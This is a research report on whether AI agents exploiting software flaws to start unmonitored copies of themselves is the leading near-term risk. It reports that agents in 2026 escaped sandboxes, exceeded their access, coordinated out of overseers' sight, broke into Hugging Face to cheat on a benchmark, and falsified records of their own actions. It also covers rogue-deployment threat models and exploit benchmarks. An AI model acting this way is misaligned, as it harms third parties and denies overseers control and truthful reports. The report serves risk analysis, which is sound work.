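# Is a model exploiting known software flaws under unmonitored access the strongest near-term AI risk?

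## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

The claim is that the greatest near-term danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is a capable model that has information about security flaws in its operator's software, gains unmonitored access, and uses them to run copies of itself without permission. "Near-term" here means roughly the next one to two years, until about the end of 2028.

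The usual setting is an AI company that uses its own models in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls this internal deployment, meaning that the system performs tasks and generates value, "but only within the organization that created it". An in-house model may run with fewer safeguards than the public version, and it often works with the company's own code and computers. If the claim is right, the company that built the model would be harmed first.

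### The terms

The *operator* is the organisation that runs a model on its own computers, here usually the company that built it. The *weights* are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A *copy* is the same weights loaded a second time, on the same machines or on others. A language model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can act over many steps, for example by opening a file, running a program, reading the result and trying something else.

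A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is code or a sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a software change that removes the vulnerability.

Security people also care about who knows of a flaw, and when. For example, a photo app might contain a mistake that lets a doctored picture make the app hand over the phone owner's contacts. In March a thief notices the mistake and starts sending such pictures. The app's maker doesn't know about it, so there is no patch for even the most careful owner to install. The flaw is a *zero-day*, meaning that the software's maker did not know of it when someone first exploited it. In April a researcher reports the mistake, the maker issues an update, and the flaw is listed in the standard public catalogue under a CVE number.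 The faulty code is the same as in March, but the flaw is now a *known vulnerability*, and it remains dangerous on every phone that hasn't been updated.

A flaw also counts as known if the operator has recorded it privately, whether or not anyone has fixed it. The claim concerns known flaws, though a sufficiently skilled model could also exploit unknown ones. OpenAI's agents used both kinds in July 2026. They reached the internet through what OpenAI (2026) called a "previously unknown zero-day vulnerability" and later took control of a machine through what Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described as a "recently disclosed vulnerability". An operator can patch a known flaw but not one that only the model has found.

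*Privilege* is what an account or program has permission to do. An ordinary account might be allowed to read one folder, while an administrator's account (called "root" on many systems) can change nearly anything on the machine. *Least privilege* means granting only the permissions a task needs. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. *Sanctioned infrastructure* means the computers and services the operator has approved for running the model.

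*Unmonitored access* is the use of computers or accounts where no person or automated system checks the agent's actions in time to stop them. Access is still unmonitored if somebody reads a complete log a week later, even though the log is useful to investigators. One common check is *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct.

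The last term is *rogue deployment*, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". A rogue deployment is internal if the agents run inside the operator's data centres and external if they run anywhere else. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

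### Six premises

With the terms fixed, the claim comes apart into six premises:

1. The model can exploit software flaws.
2. It knows of flaws in its operator's own software.
3. It gets access that nobody watches.
4. It can run copies of itself there.
5. It would do so.
6. The result is likelier, or worse, than other near-term risks.

In premise 2, "knows" means that the model can produce the relevant information and act on it, whether the information came from training data, a public catalogue or the software itself. General skill at exploiting flaws doesn't guarantee such knowledge. A model might do very well on a test built from old, published flaws and still not know which versions of which programs its operator runs.

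Premise 4 requires more than a successful break-in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a rogue frontier model would have to copy its weights elsewhere or recreate them, and that the most capable models may need a lot of specialised hardware. The paper adds that these barriers can fall, because smaller models keep improving and there are more efficient ways to run them. The barriers are also much lower inside the operator's own data centre, where the weights and the right hardware are already there.

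Premise 5 doesn't require malice or a wish to survive. Models sometimes engage in *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. If an agent started extra copies of itself merely because they helped it finish a job, premise 5 would be true. The premise does exclude cases where a person gives the order, which much of the literature treats alongside cases where the model acts alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists attacks by AI on the infrastructure that hosts it as a subject for study. That item mainly concerns attacks that a human directs, though the agenda notes that nearly all of the same work would help if no human did. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) has a single entry for "a rogue human or AI" making an unauthorised copy of the weights. The defences may well overlap, but a theft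 by a person is only weak evidence for the claim.

METR sorts its facts under means, motive and opportunity. Premises 1 and 2 are about means, premise 3 is about opportunity, and premise 5 is about motive. Premise 4 is about both means and opportunity, because it depends on what the model can do and what its surroundings allow. METR judges that agents in early 2026 plausibly had enough of all three to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

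The predicted outcome depends on premises 1 to 5 all being true, which can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. As an illustration, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

But companies run their agents so many times that premise 5 can be true of a company's agents as a whole even if nearly every run is harmless. If one run in a million ended in an attempt to start an unsanctioned copy, the chance of at least one attempt over a million independent runs would be about 63%. Real runs aren't independent, though, because the same model facing the same badly designed task may go wrong in the same way repeatedly.

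Premise 6 is a comparison, and it could be false even if the first five premises were true. Suppose a model exploits a known flaw and starts an unmonitored copy of itself, which runs on a few chips for an afternoon before an engineer notices the bill. That would be a serious security failure, but it would not be the worst AI-related harm that year if criminals had used ordinary, fully authorised models to shut down hospitals in the same months. "Strongest" could also mean either most probable or most harmful, so anyone arguing for the claim has to specify which they mean, or how they weigh probability against harm.

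### Where the idea comes from

The main source is *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a June 2024 post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It defines a rogue deployment as one "where the safety measures are absent", and sorts possible catastrophes by whether they involve one. The post generalises his earlier argument, in *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*, that the standard example of an unacceptable act by an AI is gaining full control of the computers it runs on.

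Shlegeris uses "catastrophe" to mean a final harm that nobody wants to see even once, such as an AI amassing power or starting a war. An AI getting out of the data centre is not itself a catastrophe, but it makes one likely and much harder to prevent. A catastrophe through a rogue deployment therefore happens in two stages. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, and then the unmonitored deployment does the damage. In the other kind of catastrophe, the safety measures operate throughout but fail to detect what is going on.

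Shlegeris then crosses these outcomes with three sorts of attacker. His examples, in brief:

| | The model itself | A rogue insider | An outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue internal deployment | Hacks the data centre and runs there unseen | Runs a private, unmonitored version with the safety training removed | Breaks in, uses the model where it is and takes away only the output |
| Rogue external deployment | Sends out its own weights | Carries the weights out | Steals the weights |
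| No rogue deployment | Slowly sabotages safety research, or manipulates opinion | Has little advantage over an outsider | Tricks the model into dangerous help |

The claim belongs in the top left cell because its central case is an unnoticed copy of the model inside the company's own data centre. Flaws in the operator's software could also help a model send its weights elsewhere, which would move the case down a row.

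The argument for singling out rogue deployments is that starting one could take much less work than taking over anything important. An AI not wildly smarter than people would need a great many actions for a takeover, and the safety measures could catch it at any of them. Starting a rogue deployment could take very little work if the model already has access to its own weights and to computing power. Once the deployment exists, the model can carry out the long series of suspicious actions unwatched. Even a small deployment might be enough to begin with, because the model could use it to look for something larger and more lasting.

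Shlegeris thinks the internal kind may be the bigger problem. Model weights are large files, and an operator can limit how much data leaves its data centre, so a theft should be fairly easy to spot. A copy that stays inside the data centre doesn't require a large outbound transfer that the operator could detect. But the operator knows where its own data centre is and can shut it down as a last resort, which nobody can do to a copy on a stranger's computers.

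He acknowledges some of the argument's weaknesses. A model would not need a rogue deployment if a single well-chosen act could cause a catastrophe, and the best candidate he has heard for such an act is an AI corrupting the training of its successor. He also says the internal danger depends on how a company sets up its work. He thinks it is probably a large problem where models do research with direct access to weights, but is less sure that it is otherwise.

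Shlegeris's definition of a rogue deployment differs slightly from METR's. If an employee skips the safety checks out of laziness, the result is a rogue deployment under Shlegeris's definition, because the safety measures are missing, but arguably not under METR's, because a human knows about it and allowed it. If an agent starts extra copies without permission and the company's monitoring still covers them, the deployment is rogue under METR's definition but not under Shlegeris's. METR's definition fits the claim better, since the claim is about copies that run without permission, but Shlegeris's is a useful reminder that safety measures matter too.

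Neither of them asserts the claim as a whole, and it has no obvious single author. The nearest statement is in Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (March 2025), where Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, ranks rogue internal deployments first among the threats that AI control should address. AI control is the effort to keep AI systems from causing existential problems, roughly those that threaten humanity's survival or its control over its future, even if the systems try to subvert the safeguards. The ranking covers dangers from misaligned models, those with aims their makers did not intend. It does not compare them with the dangers of people misusing obedient models, and it has no one-to-two-year limit. Greenblatt most fears a version in which the AI quietly uses a large fraction of a company's computing power and can tamper with anything running there. He thinks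 this is most plausible once AI systems do most AI research by themselves, but even then he calls the viability of such deployments "quite unclear".

Greenblatt also remarks that many of these failures need no literal hacking, which is a problem for the claim. In Shlegeris's easiest case, a model's job already gives it access to its own weights and some computing power, so it could start an unsanctioned copy without exploiting any flaw. That failure would not depend on premise 1 or 2, and patching would not prevent it.

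### Escape, administrator rights and running a copy

News reports tend to use "going rogue" for three different events involving AI agents. An agent *escapes* when it acts on systems outside the sandbox meant to hold it. It *gains privilege* when it obtains rights that nobody granted it, up to full administrator control. It *starts a rogue deployment* when it sets agents running somewhere, or in some way, that no human knows of or has approved.

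Any one of these can happen without the others. An agent could escape a sandbox but have only the rights of an anonymous visitor to a website, or gain root on a machine that isn't connected to any other. A model with legitimate access to its own weights could start a copy without escaping from anywhere. Redwood Research's list therefore has separate entries for permission escalation and rogue deployments, as different breaches of the rules a company relies on. Administrator rights can still make a copy easier to start and hide.

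An agent that has escaped, or has made itself an administrator, may still depend on a model running on approved computers. If so, the operator can stop the agent by ending that run, although programs it left behind may carry on. A rogue deployment continues after the original run ends. To stop it, the operator has to find it first and, if it is external, persuade or compel somebody else to shut it down.

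By this standard, the OpenAI incident of July 2026 was an escape together with several gains in privilege because, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in the company's own evaluation runs carried out the intrusions, rather than copies that had set themselves up elsewhere. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, draws a similar boundary. He writes that breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment have both happened, while full escape and what he calls insider infiltration remain hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

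## How well can models find and exploit software flaws?

Most of the evidence on premise 1 comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. In some tasks, the model receives a description of a flaw and has to exploit it. In others, it receives only the software and has to find a flaw that nobody has reported. In the most elaborate tasks, it starts on one machine in a simulated network and has to chain several break-ins together to reach the others.

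Exploiting a described flaw is the easiest, because someone else has already found it. A large program has many places where a mistake could be, and the description points to the right one. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the four difficulty levels of CyberGym, an older benchmark, differ only in how much information the agent gets, and at level 0 it gets only the source code.

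To pass a CyberGym task, an agent only has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program and not the patched one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that this proves an attacker could reach the flaw, but does not prove the attacker could do any harm with it. To exploit the flaw, the model has to turn the crash into control over what the machine does next. A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was "substantially behind" its Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

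These abilities are new. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. When *CyberGym* first appeared, the best agents could reproduce only about 20% of its 1,507 flaws.

### ExploitGym

OpenAI's agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark when they broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026. Academics in California, Arizona and Germany designed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped run their models on it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) turned 898 real flaws into tasks. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core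 of the operating system.

For each task, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It has to build an exploit that runs code on a separate target machine with rights it shouldn't have. The target holds a secret string, new for each attempt, that the agent can read only with those rights. If the agent submits the right string, a second AI agent checks the record of the attempt to confirm that the exploit used the flaw in the task and not an easier one. This judging seems reliable. On 58 attempts that two of the researchers had also judged by hand, a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them every time and a Claude judge 56 times.

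For the first results, from May 2026, the researchers gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the usual software defences switched off. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks where a model had succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total of 898 | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
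| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The best score was only 17%, but Anthropic's best result rose tenfold in about two months, between the release of Opus 4.6 in February and the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. The kernel results matter most for the claim, because an agent that can exploit the kernel may be able to take over the machine its sandbox runs on. Only two models completed more than one kernel task. GPT-5.5's successes took about 50 minutes and cost about $23 on average.

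The totals leave out many successful break-ins that used a different flaw from the one in the task. Mythos Preview captured the secret string this way in 69 further tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 90. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby, but in a few cases it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched for new ones. Wang and colleagues reasonably excluded these results because they wanted to compare models on the same flaws. But a company whose agent has taken over a machine is no better off because the agent used a different flaw.

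Some of the tasks may be impossible. Not every flaw is exploitable, and the benchmark has no complete set of worked solutions. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) remain unsolved by any model after many attempts in its own testing. Models have solved each of the other 700 at least once, compared with 239 across all the experiments in the May paper. So if one model fails to exploit a flaw in two hours, another model may succeed, or the same model may succeed with more time.

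By September the top score was far higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures. This score is only loosely comparable with May's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised benchmark with 869 tasks, no internet access, and a limit on the amount of text the model could produce instead of a time limit.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known V8 flaws from Carnegie Mellon University. In May, Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution on 21 of them. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated Astra's score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same version of V8 and used that. (Mythos Preview had built an unusually reliable exploit for the flaw that defeated Astra, so the models' strengths don't line up neatly.)

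To avoid the memory problem, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on these. Scoring may explain some of the drop from 100%, because the older test credits the best of five attempts and OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution. Still, the lower figure is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against a flaw published last month. The perfect score is more relevant to an operator years behind on its updates.

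### Flaws that nobody had reported

Anthropic first tested Mythos Preview by having it look for unknown flaws (zero-days) and build exploits for them. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company did this because no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure the model. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the security chapter in the model's system card, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in both open-source and closed-source programs with little human steering. Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners. Cheng and colleagues say they were most worried by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

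They also report a test that comes closer to a controlled measurement. It uses 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All 12 became public after January 1, 2026, by which time the tested models' training data had ended, and the models had to find each flaw themselves. Given eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took a simulated $35 million. Smart contracts aren't much like the software in a data centre, so the test is better evidence of models' general ability to find flaws than of a threat to data centre operators.

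OpenAI's security experts chose a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened against attack, and told Astra to break them. The experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It found unknown flaws in the browser and after 29 hours had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the public release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of its safety framework.

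Outside testing gives a more moderate picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on a benchmark that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It isn't clear why this differs from OpenAI's browser result. Irregular may define "hardened" more strictly, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and more helpers.

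### Attacks across a whole network

AISI's main network test, "The Last Ones", simulates a cyberattack on a company. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

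A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports the first completion of a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both improvements came after the model had been announced, so an operator that tests a model only once, before its release, could miss a jump like this in the versions its own staff are using.

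AISI also estimates the length of security task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can no longer measure these two models properly because they succeed on nearly all of its longest tasks.

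Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are clearly weaker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, compares closed models with Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average and finished once in 10 attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best finished 6 and 7 times. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 earned 32% for partial progress but never achieved full code execution, whereas the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

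In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns that the new figure comes from matching open models with closed ones released before the April jump, so it doesn't show how soon an open model will equal Mythos Preview. If one does, the claim will apply to many more operators, because any firm with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, including firms with nobody to monitor it.

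### Missing safeguards and missing defenders

Nearly all of these scores come from models with their safeguards switched off, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them. The public can't use these models, so a sceptic could fairly say the tests don't show whether publicly available models could break into real companies.

The safeguards make a large difference. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's ordinary filters turned back on, the filters blocked it before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it made no progress towards an exploit.

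But the claim is about in-house models, which may run without those filters. The agents in the July 2026 intrusions did, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI also disables some safety filters in its tests and gives models open internet access, according to its *Incident Report* on a case of its own that month. So on this point the benchmarks are close to the situation the claim describes. That situation may become less common, since OpenAI says it now monitors all internal use of Astra in which the model has tools.

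The lack of human defenders in tests is a more serious problem for the claim. Standard software defences cut Mythos Preview's successes on ExploitGym by about 70% and GPT-5.5's by more than 80%, though both models still succeeded at times. Nobody has published a comparable figure for human defenders. AISI's test networks have no one watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It is building networks with active defences. For now, the best evidence is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where the agents reached live production systems. This shows that such an attack can succeed, but a single case can't establish how often it would.

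"The Last Ones" also starts the model inside the network, whereas an outside criminal would first have to get in. This difference from real attacks matters less here, because an agent working inside its operator's data centre has often been given that much access already.

Short time limits and single attempts make the scores understate what models can do, and AISI expects results on its networks to keep improving beyond the budgets it allows. Cheating inflates the scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in every one of its security evaluations. Neither error seems large enough to change the conclusion that models can exploit real flaws. Premise 1 is true of the best models when the target is ordinary software with ordinary weaknesses, but it is still uncertain for systems with good defences and alert staff.

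### How a model could learn of its operator's flaws

Premise 2 needs separate evidence, because benchmark designers give the agent a flaw, or at least choose its target. A model could learn of flaws in its operator's software in four main ways.

Public notices are one source of knowledge about software flaws, and they account for how OpenAI's agents knew of the recently disclosed Linux flaw they used to take control of a machine on July 19, 2026. The agents had noticed that the machine ran an affected version. An agent without internet access may be able to rely on memory, as Astra did on ExploitBench. The training data of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which was released on September 1. Such a model could in principle remember flaws only a few months old.

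A model could also learn of flaws through its assigned work, because operators have started asking models to look for them. In the summer of 2026, AISI spent two weeks having several models search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found several real ones. OpenAI has used its models to search for flaws in its critical infrastructure since the July incident. These examples document how a model learns of flaws, but it is only an inference that a model might later use that information against the operator. A model doesn't normally remember one job when it starts the next, so the information would have to reach a later agent through saved notes, access to the company's bug reports or further training.

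Agents can also learn from each other. OpenAI's agents passed information to one another through a shared internal service, and some of it helped others get onto the internet. In a separate run on July 19, agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. If one capable or lucky agent finds a flaw and leaves notes, agents that read them can exploit the flaw without being able to find it themselves.

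A model can also discover the flaw itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they found several unknown flaws in a program the company hosted for them. OpenAI has since built a test of this ability, Sandbox Bench, with 22 targets modelled on kinds of software in its internal systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets, including one of the three programs that control which outside addresses a machine may contact, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI notes that its security doesn't depend on these components alone, because it runs such software inside further layers of containment.

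Astra had the source code in that test, as an agent working on its operator's own programs often would, but it might manage without the code. On a separate benchmark of 262 compiled programs without source code, it worked out how 99.2% of them functioned when it had four tries at each.

Premise 2 was therefore true for at least one operator in 2026, by three of the four routes, although the claim concerns only known flaws and discovery goes beyond those. Whether it is true for other operators depends on what software they run and how quickly they fix it, which no benchmark measures.

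## What happened when OpenAI's models attacked OpenAI's own systems?

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of their sandboxes, took control of parts of the company's research network and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do any of it. The case matters for the claim mainly because, on July 19, agents used a published flaw to take over one of OpenAI's machines. That step came late, and the agents used other methods for most of the incident.

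Two long accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the Hugging Face attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. For this investigation, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

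### The message board

OpenAI's sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud, and many of them had no internet connection. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and downloads new ones. The agents could connect to Artifactory, which could connect to the internet. Many agents used the same copy with a shared login.

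The trouble started with training tasks that agents could not finish. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed. On May 12 another agent needed a protein database file and reasoned that some other agent might have it, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and over time added their own. None of this required exploiting a flaw, because the shared login let agents write to Artifactory.

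Agents then began exploiting software flaws. On May 26 they used one to make Artifactory send requests to outside websites for them, and they shared the method on the message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the time it happened, but the leaders who handled the next incident didn't know how much it mattered.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed login credentials, and it gave them administrator rights. "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" one of them wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI later showed the passage at the Black Hat security conference, and Axios quotes it in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents gave themselves two administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service. By July 4 they were using Artifactory so heavily that it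 crashed.

Engineers investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and the add-ons. They took Artifactory offline, blocked the June flaw and told JFrog about it. They also rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Security tests resumed on July 7. The rebuilt service kept the agents off the internet for less than two days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the new tests, tens of thousands of agents worked on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Just after midnight on July 8 (times here are UTC), agents got back on the internet through a zero-day in Artifactory, separate from the June flaw. On July 9, two agents also independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to go online, it ran into OpenAI's network controls and got past them, also through Artifactory.

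Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave notes in the rebuilt service and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were still a small minority of the agents in the tests.

OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone, but they used the board to divide up the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents settled on words for claiming, pausing and vetoing an action. After one of them posted under another's name by mistake, at least 19 adopted cryptographic signatures. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably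 would not have, although the group's coordination sometimes broke down.

Most of this effort went into cheating on the test. Agents suspected that Hugging Face held something that would help, such as records of earlier runs. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it uploaded a doctored dataset that made a Hugging Face server return private files, including credentials for the company's live systems. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in. That afternoon a different agent got a Hugging Face server to run its commands.

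Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours took part in the attack, which involved about 700 agents in total. A few stayed out of it. One described the hacking as "clearly unethical", according to OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers, which are servers that process datasets. They gained root access on at least one underlying machine, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one) in under 13 hours. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents also used accounts on four other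 online services, including one as a relay and another as storage.

The attack could have been much worse for Hugging Face's users. The agents changed one of the company's private code repositories, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company checked that the software it distributes was clean.

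The attack had already weakened before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended those runs, but they don't know what it was.

Three days later, Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but not which model the system used. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

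### July 19

Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own network at the same time. From July 9, some tried to replace trusted test software with a version they controlled. They planted the substitute, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On July 13, agents used another unknown flaw to run code inside Artifactory and take the secret key it uses to sign administrators' credentials. Anyone with that key could make themselves an administrator.

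OpenAI's list of key events then has a six-day gap, ending at 12:03 on July 19, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity.

The step that best fits the claim came that afternoon. Agents noticed that the machine running their sandbox had the recently published Linux flaw, so they obtained an existing exploit and adapted it to that machine. By 15:59 they had root access and could move from there to connected systems. Nobody had pointed them to the flaw, and they did not need to discover anything new.

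In the separate run that day, agents found the stolen signing key, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. The later agents used it to make themselves administrators without breaking in again.

Agents also gained full administrator rights over one of OpenAI's cloud clusters. OpenAI seems to attribute this to the run that found the key, while Axios attributes it to the agents that had exploited the Linux flaw. Agents obtained credentials for several internal systems and set up public entry points that may have exposed part of the research network to the internet. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that they interfered with the tool.

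At 17:34 an agent solved a test challenge as intended, with a working exploit. At 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The same day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

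### The models involved

Two models took part in the Hugging Face attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form. The other, which has no public name, did most of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it. The company's first statement called it a "pre-release model", which suggested it was the next product, but OpenAI clarified this a week later.

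Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were running on the research model and 5% on Sol. Sol's agents mostly repeated what other agents had worked out. One of them reproduced the exploit on another Hugging Face worker, then tried to get broader access, which the system denied. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private evaluation data. The separate run on July 19 used a third model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training.

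Both models at Hugging Face ran without the usual security filters or the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its public versions, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. These omissions seem to have mattered a lot. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software setup of its public coding tool could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99%.

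So the incident is better evidence about in-house models than about those customers use. The research model is an especially difficult case because nobody intends to release it, so it would never get a pre-release safety review.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times between July 30 and August 16. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

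To test whether this larger set was complete, they picked 100 board messages at random and searched for the agent behind each. They matched 99 to an agent in the set, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board between July 7 and 13. The outside check is therefore fairly strong on what the agents wrote and did that week.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Agents running on that same model had joined the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified records of the agent's own actions. All the falsification they found was small in scale and seemed intended to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. More ambitious tampering might have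 left no trace, but if it had happened, the investigators would have expected to see some intermediate cases.

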